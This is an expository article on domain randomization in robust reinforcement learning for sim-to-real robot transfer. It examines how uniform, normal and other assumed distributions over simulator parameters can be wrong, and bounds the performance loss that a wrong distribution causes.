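# Assuming a normal or uniform distribution over environment parameters in robust reinforcement learning, and what happens when the assumption is wrong

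## Training one policy for many possible environments

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward. The goal of robust reinforcement learning is behavior that also works when the environment differs from the one used in training. In robotics, trial and error on real hardware is slow and can break the machine, so most training takes place in a simulator, and some difference between the simulator and the real environment is nearly unavoidable.

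Domain randomization, a common approach, trains the policy in many versions of a simulator instead of one. It redraws masses, friction coefficients, delays and other physical constants at random, usually once per episode (one attempt at the task). Most methods draw each constant from its own uniform or normal distribution. Researchers often choose these distributions for convenience, and errors in them affect the trained policy.

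### The objective and the training loop

The standard model of a control task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, π, maps each state to an action or to a distribution over actions.

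*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) studies the classic cart-pole problem. A pendulum is hinged to a motorized cart on a short track, and the controller must swing the pendulum up and keep it balanced. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The action is a motor voltage between −10 and 10 volts. In the balancing task, the controller earns a reward at each step if the cart is within 0.2 meters of the center and the pendulum is within 0.2 radians of upright.

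Physical constants enter through the rule for the next state. Xu and Tran's equations of motion need the mass of the cart (0.94 kg), the mass of the pendulum (0.23 kg), two damping coefficients and several properties of the motor. Collect the constants that a simulator lets its user change into a list ξ, the domain parameters. Each value of ξ yields a different MDP, with the same task but different dynamics. The return of policy π in the environment with parameters ξ is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

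J(π, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The real cart-pole is also an environment, and the simulator only approximates it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between the returns that one policy earns in the two. A policy that works equally well at any friction has no performance gap from a wrong friction coefficient, however large the error. Xu and Tran used one model to train both a balancing policy and a swing-up policy for a real cart-pole. The balancing policy, trained at a single set of constants, worked on the hardware immediately. The first swing-up policy switched the voltage between its limits so fast that a plastic wheel on the cart broke after about two seconds.

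Domain randomization replaces the return in one environment with an average over many:

maximize over π:  J(π) = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)}[ J(π, ξ) ]

where p(ξ) is the domain-parameter distribution. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, call this outer expectation the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes p(ξ) a set of exchange rates. A change to the policy that gains 10 points in one environment and loses 50 in another a tenth as likely raises the objective, and with different probabilities the same change would lower it. Robust methods may instead maximize the return in the worst environment of some set, or under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that supposedly includes the true one. They then need no single p(ξ), though somebody still has to choose the set.

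For the averaged version, *Distilled Domain Randomization* (Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues, 2021) gives the full distribution for a small real cart-pole. The cart mass and pole mass are normally distributed, with means of 0.38 kg and 0.127 kg and standard deviations of 0.076 kg and 0.0254 kg, respectively. The friction coefficient between cart and rail is uniform between 0.01 and 0.03.

1. Draw ξ from p(ξ). One draw might be a 0.41 kg cart, a 0.115 kg pole and a friction coefficient of 0.027.
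2. Set the simulator to those values and run an episode with the current policy, recording states, actions and rewards. The values stay constant until the episode ends.
3. Repeat with fresh draws until there is a batch of episodes.
4. Adjust the policy, normally the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the average return over the batch.
5. Go back to the first step, and stop when the average no longer improves. The policy then runs on the real cart-pole without further training.

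Practitioners usually draw the environment parameters once per episode, although Muratore and colleagues note that this has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing them at every time step would make the training signal much noisier and would often mean rebuilding the simulated scene each time. Keeping ξ constant within an episode is also formally convenient. Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, show that it makes each episode of their training a proper MDP, so training amounts to optimizing one policy over a family of MDPs.

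In the basic method, the policy does not receive ξ as an input, so it applies the same voltage to a light cart and a heavy cart in the same state unless it has a memory of how the cart has responded. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) acknowledges that this limits how far a policy can adapt to each environment.

The procedure can help a good deal. In *GzDRL* (2026), a policy for balancing a pendulum on a quadrotor, trained with parameters varying by up to 10 percent, scored about 643 on a thousand randomized test episodes, against about 440 for a policy trained at fixed values. Scores varied widely between episodes, and the test environments were also simulated draws, so the gain is robustness to the kind of variation the experimenters had assumed. Results on hardware were less consistent. Xu and Tran added a filter to smooth the voltage, then tried several randomization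 schemes for the swing-up. Policies trained without randomization never brought the real pendulum near upright. Randomizing all the physical parameters, or four of them, by up to 10 percent also failed to produce a working controller, but varying three motor constants by up to 5 percent succeeded. Xu and Tran treat this as evidence from a limited set of experiments and suspect that the broader ranges were unrealistic.

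### Parametric families

In general, p(ξ) can have any shape. A parametric family, p_φ(ξ), restricts it to distributions that share one form and differ only in a few numbers φ. Three families matter most here, each given for a single parameter ξ.

The uniform distribution has φ = (a, b), the ends of an interval:

p(ξ) = 1/(b − a) for a ≤ ξ ≤ b, and 0 elsewhere

*Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the most common form of domain randomization as drawing each parameter's value uniformly from its own closed interval at the start of each episode. For the friction coefficient above, the density is 50 everywhere between 0.01 and 0.03.

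The normal distribution has φ = (μ, σ), its mean and standard deviation:

p(ξ) = exp(−(ξ − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

It has one hump, it is symmetric, and its density is positive at every real number.

The beta distribution lives on an interval, like the uniform, but can bend. Write x = (ξ − a)/(b − a) for the position of ξ within the interval. Then, with φ = (α, β) and the ends a and b held fixed,

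p(ξ) = x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1) / ((b − a) B(α, β))

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Setting α = β = 1 gives back the uniform distribution, while α = β = 2 gives a single hump, a pair that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses to illustrate starting beliefs. On the friction interval the hump reaches 75 at 0.02 and falls to zero at both ends. Values of α and β below 1 pile the probability up at the ends instead. No values produce two humps inside the interval.

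Real simulators have many parameters, and the usual way to define a distribution over them is to multiply one-dimensional densities, which assumes that the parameters are independent. Muratore and colleagues report that the vast majority of algorithms do this, with a normal or uniform distribution for each parameter, and that this greatly simplifies matters but severely limits what the distribution can express. The full cart-pole distribution of Brosseit and colleagues covers 15 parameters, ten normal and five uniform, so specifying it takes 30 numbers, two per parameter. A joint normal distribution over 15 parameters would need 105 correlations in addition to its means and standard deviations.

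### A belief about one system, or variation across many

The symbol p(ξ) can represent either real variation in the domain parameters or uncertainty about them, and researchers switch freely between the two meanings. Muratore and colleagues define the domain parameters as random variables with an unknown distribution, which suggests that the parameters really vary. Elsewhere in the same review, they interpret the distribution over simulators as a representation of uncertainty. Brosseit and colleagues likewise assume that the domain parameters follow a parametric distribution, but then test on one physical cart-pole, whose mass has a single value.

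The distribution p(ξ) can represent a belief about a single environment. If a laboratory owns one cart with an unknown friction coefficient of 0.028, the return that matters is J(π, 0.028). Friction has no true distribution here, so p(ξ) can only be a better or worse summary of what the engineers have reason to think. If its shape is wrong, training runs too many episodes at values that the evidence makes unlikely, or too few at the true value. Measurement helps by narrowing the distribution. *BayesSim* (2019), for example, computes a posterior over simulator parameters from observations of the real system. If the data can identify the friction, the posterior concentrates around 0.028, and its exact shape matters less as it narrows.

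Suppose a company ships ten thousand carts with wheels from two suppliers. Half of the carts have friction close to 0.012 and half close to 0.028. The average return over the fleet is what matters, so there is a true distribution of friction, and an assumed distribution with the wrong shape is factually wrong about the fleet. An engineer who fits a normal distribution gets a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.008. About 38 percent of the training episodes then have friction between 0.016 and 0.024, where there are no carts. Measuring more carts makes the two peaks clearer but does not narrow the true distribution.

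A single machine's behavior can also vary. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) observes that a race car's dynamics change with speed, temperature and road surface, so one fixed calibration is not enough.

Under the belief reading, the averaged objective is justified if the true MDP is itself a draw from the prior. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) proves that a policy's average return over the posterior then equals its expected return at test time. An engineer with a fleet can check a similar condition by measuring carts, but with one robot there is nothing to check the prior against, so it has to rest on engineering judgment. The paper also explains that memory helps because the early part of an episode carries information about which environment the policy is in, and the best policy uses it. The analysis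 allows both readings at once. For example, an engineer who has measured only five carts from the fleet has a belief about a distribution, which in the notation here is uncertainty about φ as well as ξ.

### Five errors

A policy may fail on the real system for at least five reasons, which are easy to confuse but require different fixes.

The mildest error is *wrong numbers within the right family*. For example, friction across the fleet might be uniform, but between 0.02 and 0.04 instead of between 0.01 and 0.03. More data corrects this without any change of method. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured how much such a correction can improve performance, using a simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and rod length as a stand-in for the real robot. Training at the engineer's initial guess gave a return of about −771 (closer to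 zero is better). Ten recorded runs of the hidden system were enough to re-estimate the mass and rod length and bring the return to −344.

If the assumed distribution is from the *wrong family*, more data alone won't fix the error. A normal distribution has one peak whatever its mean and standard deviation, so it can't match the two peaks of the fleet with two suppliers. Ten thousand measurements would determine the best-fitting normal distribution very precisely, but its peak would still be at a value that no cart has.

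*Missing support* means that the true value has probability or density zero, so training never visits it. This also happened to Rizvi and Tomar, whose widest band around the initial guess covered masses from 0.5 to 1.5, while the true mass was 2.0. The error can occur even when the family of distributions is suitable, since a wider interval removes it. A normal distribution strictly avoids the error because its density is never zero, but a value at least five standard deviations from the mean comes up only about once in 1.7 million draws, which may have the same effect in practice.

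A policy can perform poorly even when the randomized range contains the true parameters. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states the usual expectation that such a policy will be able to perform. Rizvi and Tomar tested a uniform range from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters, which contains the true values, and got −749, hardly better than with no data at all. Their explanation is that one policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. They concede that the wide range may have needed more than the 75,000 training steps they allowed, and they tested only one task with two unknowns.

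*Wrong dependence* between parameters can arise even when each parameter's own distribution is exactly right. *GzDRL* scales mass and inertia independently. If a quadrotor gains mass evenly throughout its body, its inertia grows in proportion, but independent draws can produce one that is nearly 10 percent heavier and nearly 10 percent easier to turn. When the distribution is read as a belief, even constants with no physical link can be dependent, because the same data constrain them jointly. *TAM* (2026) points out that several parameter settings can explain the same observed motion, and *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) that a recording can determine some combinations of parameters precisely and others only loosely. Still, a policy can work even if its training ignores dependence. Xu and Tran's only successful policy was trained by varying three constants, two of which were the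 motor's torque constant and its back-EMF constant. These are equal in SI units in an ideal motor, so varying each on its own produced motors that could not exist.

The last error is *a simulator that no parameter value makes correct*. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish wrong parameter values from wrong models, such as those that treat bending links as rigid, and from effects that simulators leave out, such as wear and heat. *ASAP* (2025) similarly separates inaccurate robot descriptions from real dynamics that are hard to simulate. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* notes that when a real material is outside the class that the simulator can express, fitting can at best find a good match within that class. Every p(ξ) is then wrong, whatever its family, and the fix is a better model or a learned correction to the existing one. Rizvi and Tomar expect broad randomization to help more in this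 situation, but they tested only a simulator that could match its target exactly.

When an experiment fails, it is hard to tell which of these errors caused the failure. Brosseit and colleagues saw more failures on the real cart-pole than on their other machine, across all the methods they compared. They strongly believe that the simulator misses some of the friction between the cart-pole's soft plastic wheel and the metal rail. Policies from ordinary randomized training did not transfer, which they blame on too narrow a distribution. Both explanations may be right. A better friction model would test the first, and widening the distribution would test the second.

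## What a normal or uniform distribution assumes, and how each assumption fails

In most robotics papers, the distribution p(ξ) is a table of ranges that the researchers chose by hand. This table is a complete probability model. It determines how often each value of each parameter appears in training and, unless the researchers specify otherwise, how often any two values occur together.

### Ranges in recent papers

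*SSR* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to cross difficult terrain and uses the three usual kinds of range, all uniform. It draws ground friction from an absolute interval, 0.2 to 1.25, adds an offset of between −2 and 12.5 kg to the mass of the robot's base, and multiplies the strength of the motors by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. *LocoWM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar ranges for a four-legged robot on wheels that carries a tray, but it draws the factors that scale the stiffness and damping of the motor controllers log-uniformly. The logarithm of each factor is uniform, so intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. For example, a factor between 0.8 and 0.9 is as likely as one between 0.96 and 1.08.

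Normal distributions are more common for lighting and sensor noise than for physical constants. *TDC* (2026), which covers contact-rich tasks such as wiping a whiteboard, draws the light's intensity and color temperature from normal distributions but position offsets from uniform ones. *SSR* adds normally distributed noise to some pixels of its depth images.

The ranges vary a good deal, even between robots of the same kind. The table below adds three works: *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026); *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026); and *Beyond Binary* (2026), in which a robot hand inserts a peg into a hole. Static friction resists the start of sliding, and dynamic friction acts once sliding has begun.

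| Work | Robot | Friction | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SSR* | humanoid | ground 0.2–1.25 | base −2 to +12.5 kg |
| *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* | humanoid | static 0.3–1.6, dynamic 0.3–1.2 | hand 0 to +1 kg |
| Zhao and colleagues | four legs with wheels | static 0.5–1.0, dynamic 0.5–0.8 | base −1 to +2 kg |
| Jenelten and colleagues | bicycle | static 0.5–1.2, dynamic 0.5–1.2 | 0.9–1.1 times nominal |
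| *Beyond Binary* | hand with peg | peg static 0.2–0.4, dynamic 0.1–0.2 | peg 0.03–0.04 kg |

Muratore and colleagues described independent named distributions like these as common practice in 2021. They are simple to specify and sample. Giving each of ten parameters its own uniform or normal distribution takes 20 numbers in total, while a joint histogram with ten bins per parameter would need about ten billion. Sampling takes one call to a random number generator per parameter. An engineer can add an eleventh parameter without changing the other ten, and can often set its distribution from a data sheet and a guess at the tolerance.

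*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns, however, that performance can be highly sensitive to which parameters vary and over what ranges, and that people typically have to tune both by hand for each problem. A range tuned this way may not reflect what anyone believes about the hardware. In *Beyond Binary*, the static friction of the hand is between 0.5 and 0.7 for the peg task, but between 1.9 and 2.0 when the hand balances a ball on a plate. If the fingertips are the same in both tasks, at most one of these ranges can describe them.

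### A single peak

Suppose a robot works on two kinds of surface. Half of the surfaces have friction near 0.2 and half near 0.8. Within each kind, friction is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. An engineer measures many surfaces and fits one normal distribution by matching the mean and variance:

mean = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5

variance = 0.05² + 0.3² = 0.0925, so the standard deviation is 0.304

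The first term of the variance is the spread within each kind of surface, and the second is the squared distance of each kind's mean from the overall mean. The second term is 36 times as large, so the fitted width mostly reflects the gap between the peaks.

The fitted distribution puts about 26 percent of its probability between 0.4 and 0.6, but only about 3 in 100,000 real surfaces fall in that range. It puts another 5 percent below zero, where there are no real surfaces.

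For example, suppose the robot must fix one setting, a, before it touches the surface. This setting might be a braking force, expressed as the friction for which that force is ideal. The attempt succeeds only if a is within 0.15 of the true friction.

| Setting | Success rate under the fitted normal | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 38% | 0.1% |
| a = 0.2 | 24% | 50% |

Training on the fitted distribution leads to a = 0.5, since no other setting has a higher success rate under that distribution. On the real surfaces, it is the worst setting between the two peaks. The simulated success rate of 38 percent does not reveal this failure, because it was calculated from the same wrong distribution.

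A uniform distribution is not much better. If friction is uniform between 0.1 and 0.9, every setting from 0.25 to 0.75 has a simulated success rate of 37.5 percent. Because the objective is flat over that range, small random differences in training determine whether the robot ends up at 0.25, where its real success rate is 49 percent, or at 0.5.

The problem remains even if the robot gets a second attempt on the same surface. Under the fitted normal, the best pair of settings is 0.35 and 0.65, which together cover the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 and have a predicted success rate of 68 percent. The true rate is 50 percent, because each setting covers only the inner half of one peak. Trying 0.2 and then 0.8 would succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

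With a different reward, the same mistake costs nothing. Let the robot pay the squared difference between its setting and the friction. For any distribution,

E[(a − ξ)²] = (a − E[ξ])² + Var(ξ)

The best setting is the mean, and the lowest achievable cost is the variance. The fitted normal has the correct mean and variance by construction, so it gives the best setting, 0.5, and predicts the cost correctly, even though the true distribution has two peaks.

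Real rewards often mix the two cases. Xu and Tran's swing-up reward for their cart-pole consists mainly of squared terms in the position, velocity, angle and voltage, but it includes a penalty of 100 when the cart is more than 0.23 meters from the center. The reward therefore jumps at that distance, as it does at the success threshold above. The squared terms don't guarantee that only the mean matters either, because they are squares of the state, not of the physical constants, and the state can depend on those constants in a complicated way.

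### Symmetry, tails and edges

A normal distribution makes errors of equal size in either direction equally likely. This often describes delays poorly, because a controller can respond much later than usual but can't respond before it receives a measurement. Lee (2026) warns in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that missed deadlines change the effective delay and can make control erratic.

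Suppose the delay is 10 milliseconds in 90 percent of runs and 40 milliseconds in the other 10 percent, when the computer is busy. The mean is 13 and the standard deviation is 9. A normal distribution with these values assigns 7 percent probability to negative delays and only 0.1 percent to delays of 40 milliseconds or more. The slow runs, which are probably the dangerous ones, become more than 70 times rarer in training than in reality. The uniform range of 0 to 15 milliseconds in Zhao and colleagues' simulator would omit this machine's slow runs altogether. Lee advises measuring both the average delay and its variation, and reproducing both.

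A uniform distribution is symmetric about its midpoint, but an engineer can place the midpoint away from the nominal value. In *SSR*, the range for base mass is centered 5.25 kg above nominal, and only 14 percent of draws are lighter than nominal. This is sensible if robots pick up loads more often than they lose parts.

The tails of a normal distribution also extend to values that make no physical sense. Muratore and colleagues know of no research suggesting that implausible simulations, such as those with negative masses, are useful, and they note that such simulations can become numerically unstable. How often a normal distribution produces negative values depends on its standard deviation relative to its mean. For the cart-pole masses of Brosseit and colleagues, the standard deviation is 20 percent of the mean, so about one draw in 3.5 million would be negative. For the friction of the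 two surfaces, it is 61 percent of the mean, so one draw in 20 is negative.

There are several ways to correct negative draws, and each changes the distribution. Setting them to zero would put one training episode in 20 on a surface with no friction. Discarding them raises the mean friction from 0.50 to 0.53. Muratore and colleagues suggest working with the logarithm of a mass and exponentiating it before it enters the simulator, which guarantees a positive number. If the logarithm is normal, the mass follows a lognormal distribution, which is skewed to the right. The engineer is then no longer assuming a normally distributed mass, perhaps unintentionally. According to the review, most existing methods can't guarantee physical plausibility.

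The uniform distribution has no tails, so it avoids negative values if its lower bound is at least zero. But it needs exact bounds. In *SSR*, a friction of 0.20 is as likely as one of 0.70, while 0.19 never occurs. Such a sharp cutoff is unlikely to match either a real collection of floors or anyone's knowledge of them. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* also notes that nothing guarantees the real system lies within the ranges, or that they cover it well.

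A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, but training can still miss its tails if it draws too few values. Modern simulators run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel. Zhao and colleagues draw the mass, inertia and friction once for each copy, when the simulator starts, instead of once per episode. Jenelten and colleagues do the same for friction and mass, usually with 4,096 copies. If such a parameter had a normal distribution, the expected number of copies more than four standard deviations from the mean would be about 0.26, so most training runs would contain none, however long they lasted.

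The edges of the ranges also matter more as the number of parameters grows. With one uniform parameter, 10 percent of draws fall in the outermost 5 percent at either end of the range. With ten independent uniform parameters, 65 percent of draws have at least one value that extreme, so most of the sampled robots are unusual even if each range seems moderate on its own.

### Where the probability lies within a range

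A uniform distribution assumes that equal intervals between its bounds are equally likely, though engineers sometimes choose it because it seems to assume nothing beyond the bounds themselves. Whether the assumption holds depends on the scale used for the parameter. If a damping coefficient is uniformly distributed, its logarithm and reciprocal are not.

Two projects with robot hands happen to use the same range with different distributions. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), from OpenAI, multiplies joint damping by a log-uniform factor between 0.3 and 3.0. de Bakker, Hejna and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models*, multiply joint stiffness and damping by a uniform factor between 0.3 and 3.0. The consequences are quite different:

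| | Uniform, 0.3–3.0 | Log-uniform, 0.3–3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean factor | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Probability of a factor below 1 | 26% | 52% |
| Probability of a factor above 2 | 37% | 18% |
| Probability of being within 10% of 0.35 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| Probability of being within 10% of 2.5 | 18.5% | 8.7% |

When the damping factor is drawn uniformly, about three quarters of the simulated hands have more damping than the nominal hand. If the real value is 0.35 times nominal, both ranges contain it, but log-uniform sampling draws values near it more than three times as often. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes the general point that a range containing the true value helps little if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

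The choice between a uniform and a log-uniform distribution matters much less for narrow ranges. Zhao and colleagues' log-uniform factors run from 0.8 to 1.2. Using a uniform distribution on that interval would have changed the probability of any set of values by at most about 5 percentage points. For the range from 0.3 to 3.0, the maximum change is 27 points. So an engineer who knows a parameter to within 20 percent can mostly ignore the choice, while one who knows it only to within a factor of three has to decide whether errors are more naturally differences or ratios. Both robot-hand projects produced policies that worked on real hands, so neither distribution prevented success, but the projects differ in too many other ways to show which distribution works better.

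### Independence

Static and dynamic friction are not independent, because in the standard model of friction, static friction can't be lower than dynamic friction. Sampling them independently from overlapping ranges often breaks this rule. With the ranges in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, 35 percent of independently sampled pairs would have static friction below dynamic friction, and with those of Zhao and colleagues, 30 percent would.

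Jenelten and colleagues examined the problem while training their bicycle robot in Isaac Lab, a widely used robot simulation toolkit. Its standard procedure draws static and dynamic friction independently, then lowers dynamic friction to the static value wherever it is higher. Both of their ranges run from 0.5 to 1.2, so dynamic friction is initially higher in half of all pairs. Correcting these impossible pairs has the unintended side effect of giving half of the simulated surfaces exactly equal static and dynamic friction.

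Their alternative is to draw dynamic friction first, uniformly from its range, and then draw static friction uniformly between that value and 1.2. Every pair is then in the right order, and there is no pile-up at equality. They considered a uniform distribution over all the allowed pairs, which form a triangle, but rejected it because it would shift dynamic friction toward low values. The three procedures compare as follows:

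| Procedure | Mean static friction | Mean dynamic friction | Pairs with equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, then clipping | 0.85 | 0.73 | 50% |
| Dynamic first, then static above it | 1.03 | 0.85 | none |
| Uniform over the allowed triangle | 0.97 | 0.73 | none |

Clipping, the standard procedure, gives dynamic friction exactly the same distribution as the triangle does, so the same objection applies to it. The alternative keeps dynamic friction uniform but pushes static friction upward. Only 15 percent of surfaces, instead of half, have static friction below 0.85, the middle of the range. The robot therefore practices less on ground where its tires start to slip easily, which may matter on a forest trail. Jenelten and colleagues support their method with a plot of 1,000 sampled pairs, which cover the allowed region more evenly. Even coverage is a reasonable goal when there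 are no measurements, but the plot can't show which procedure best matches real trails.

*Beyond Binary* avoids the problem by choosing ranges that don't overlap. The peg's dynamic friction is at most 0.2 and its static friction at least 0.2, so dynamic friction never exceeds static friction and no correction is needed. However, these ranges exclude some possible surfaces, such as one with a static friction of 0.35 and a dynamic friction of 0.25. Another simple way to make parameters dependent is to use the same random draw for both. *TDC* samples its parameters independently but adds a single random offset to both the horizontal and vertical focal lengths of a camera, so the two always change together.

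Dependence between parameters is harder to handle when it comes from the data. *Physical AI* gives motor strength and payload as an example. Suppose an engineer estimates both from recordings, each with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the errors have a correlation of 0.95 because the recordings mostly reveal the ratio of the two. The ratio then has a standard deviation of only about 3 percent. If the engineer keeps the two standard deviations but drops the correlation, the ratio's standard deviation in training rises to about 14 percent, and the policy has to handle accelerations that the data have ruled out. Muratore and colleagues note that system identification, which estimates a model's constants from measurements, can supply a covariance matrix from which to construct a normal distribution for each parameter. Using only the diagonal of that matrix discards the correlations.

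Sampling parameters independently can also remove information that a policy could use. *Physical AI* gives the example of appearance and friction, which are correlated for a given material. If the simulator chooses a floor's appearance and friction separately, shiny floors are no more slippery on average than rough ones, and a policy with a camera learns to ignore the shine. Lee may have such cases in mind when he warns that inconsistent combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong invariances. His notes give advice and report no experiments, but the mechanism is simple, because the camera image carries no information about grip during training.

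### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

Even with the right family of distributions, the designer must choose the width. Lee and *Physical AI* both warn that very broad ranges produce cautious policies. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* adds that such ranges can slow training or lower final performance, especially with many parameters, and that heavy randomization may do worse than a milder or more targeted version. This fits Rizvi and Tomar's results, in which the widest range contained the true pendulum's parameters but barely improved on using no data.

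It also fits Xu and Tran's cart-pole results, where only a narrow range worked on the hardware, though their experiments can't isolate the effect of width. The unsuccessful policy most similar to the successful one was trained with a wider range, but also with a fourth random parameter and a longer curriculum, which widened the ranges over 500 episodes instead of 100. The difference in performance was small in simulation. Under the strongest simulated disturbances, the successful policy brought the pendulum near upright in all 100 test runs, and the unsuccessful one in 88.

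An early study tried to choose the distribution by optimization instead. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, gave each parameter an independent normal distribution and searched for the means and variances that led to the best policy in the target environment. The search had two levels:

1. Choose a set of means and variances.
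2. Train a policy in simulators drawn from that distribution.
3. Measure the policy's return in the target environment.
4. Use the result to choose better means and variances, and repeat.

Vuong and colleagues trained policies for two standard simulated walking machines, Hopper and Walker, in one physics engine, DART, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, rather than on a robot. The random parameters were masses, damping coefficients and gravity, nine for Hopper and 15 for Walker. The starting distribution was centered on DART's own values, with a variance of 1 for every parameter. Across five random seeds, the optimized distribution improved the return by an average of 102 percent for Hopper and 80 percent for Walker. The smallest improvements were 28 percent for Hopper and 19 percent for Walker.

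This is good evidence that the numbers φ matter, but weaker evidence about width or family. The starting variance of 1 was easy to beat because it ignored each parameter's size and units. For a 2 kg link, it would make about 2 percent of masses negative. The search also changed the means along with the variances, so better centering may account for much of the gain. Every candidate distribution was normal and treated the parameters as independent. Vuong and colleagues chose this form for simplicity and suggested that more complex distributions, with dependence between parameters, might do better. The method also requires training a new policy and testing it in the target environment for every candidate.

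One argument for the usual practice is that broad, hand-set uniform ranges have often worked. Muratore and colleagues describe several successes. Tan and colleagues (2018) trained a four-legged robot with uniformly distributed parameters, and found that this, together with random pushes and a restricted set of observations, can be enough for transfer to the real machine. Siekmann and colleagues (2021) did the same for a two-legged robot. *Physical AI* reports that policies for legged robots, trained entirely in simulation with randomized dynamics and learned motor models, now routinely work on hardware without further training.

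The bicycle robot rode a mountain-bike trail at speeds above 5 meters per second after training with the simple ranges described above. Jenelten and colleagues varied fewer parameters over wider intervals than earlier work on the same machine, and found this easier to tune. They also trained a policy with no randomization or sensor noise. In simulation it survived about as often as the others and was only slightly slower, but with this policy the real robot vibrated strongly and fell at once. Some variation was necessary, although the test can't separate the effect of varying the physical parameters from the effects of the noise and the random pushes. The exact width of the ranges seems to have mattered less. The team widened them slightly before the last day of trail tests, and the distance the robot covered before a fall did not differ significantly from that on two of the three earlier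 days, though other parts of the system had also changed.

These successes show that a uniform distribution can be good enough, but they don't show that it caused the transfer. Tan and colleagues first carefully identified the robot's real parameters, which presumably put their ranges in the right place. Siekmann and colleagues considered randomized terrain and a policy with memory to be pivotal. Published results probably also overrepresent successes, since a range that fails on hardware is more likely to lead to more tuning than to a publication.

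Still, the shape of the distribution doesn't matter if one policy does as well as possible at every value in a range, because that policy maximizes the average return under every distribution on that range. The probabilities matter only when a policy must trade performance in one environment for performance in another. A walking robot that constantly corrects its balance may come close to avoiding such trade-offs. The robot that had to pick one setting for two surfaces was at the opposite extreme, because no setting worked on both. According to Muratore and colleagues, Jakobi made a broader claim in 1997, proposing that controllers that perform reliably in simulation will transfer to reality no matter how inaccurate the simulation is. That is too strong as a general rule, as the failures of Xu and Tran's policies illustrate.

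Differences between simulation and reality often matter more in tasks that depend on contact. *Physical AI* contrasts the routine success of legged robots with manipulation, where contact, deformation and vision all differ between simulation and reality and transfer typically still involves some real data.

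## How much a wrong distribution can cost, and what it takes to estimate one without a family

The loss from assuming a wrong distribution has an upper limit that depends only on the range of possible returns and the distance between the assumed and true densities.

### The basic bound

Let p(ξ) be the true density of the domain parameters and q(ξ) the assumed one. Let J_p(π) and J_q(π) be the average returns of policy π under p and q, and let π_p and π_q be the policies that maximize them. Training on q produces π_q, so using q instead of p lowers the average return under p by J_p(π_p) − J_p(π_q).

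Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) bound this loss in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*. Their short proof uses costs, but the same argument applies to rewards. Suppose every return lies between 0 and R.

1. A given policy earns the same return in a given environment whatever distribution the engineer has assumed. Its two averages differ only in their weights: J_p(π) − J_q(π) = ∫ J(π, ξ) (p(ξ) − q(ξ)) dξ.
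2. No return exceeds R, so this difference is at most R · ‖p − q‖₁ in size. Here ‖p − q‖₁ is the L1 distance, the integral of |p(ξ) − q(ξ)|, which is twice the total variation distance (TV).
3. Under q, the policy π_q does at least as well as π_p. Switching from p to q and back again therefore gives

J_p(π_q) ≥ J_q(π_q) − R‖p − q‖₁ ≥ J_q(π_p) − R‖p − q‖₁ ≥ J_p(π_p) − 2R‖p − q‖₁

The loss is at most 2R‖p − q‖₁, whether or not the densities p and q belong to a named family. In an episode of T steps with a cost of at most C_max per step, R is C_max · T, so the bound grows linearly with the length of the episode. If training stops at a policy worse than the best one under q, the bound increases by that shortfall.

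Subtracting R/2 from every return halves the constant. Both densities integrate to 1, so the subtraction leaves the difference in step 1 unchanged, and the shifted returns are at most R/2 in absolute value. The loss is then at most R‖p − q‖₁, or 2R · TV. Little further improvement is possible without more assumptions. Suppose there are two environments and two policies, and each policy earns 100 points in a different environment and none in the other. The engineer assumes the environments have probabilities of 49 and 51 percent, but the true ones are 60 and 40 percent. Training picks the policy for the second environment, which earns 40 points on average instead of 60. The total variation distance is 0.11, so the bound is 22 points and the actual loss is 20.

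The bound is usually much looser, because it includes every difference between the densities, even those that don't affect which policy is best. For the robot with two kinds of surface, the total variation distance between the fitted normal distribution and the true one is about 0.64, which makes the bound larger than R itself. Yet the loss with the squared-error cost was zero.

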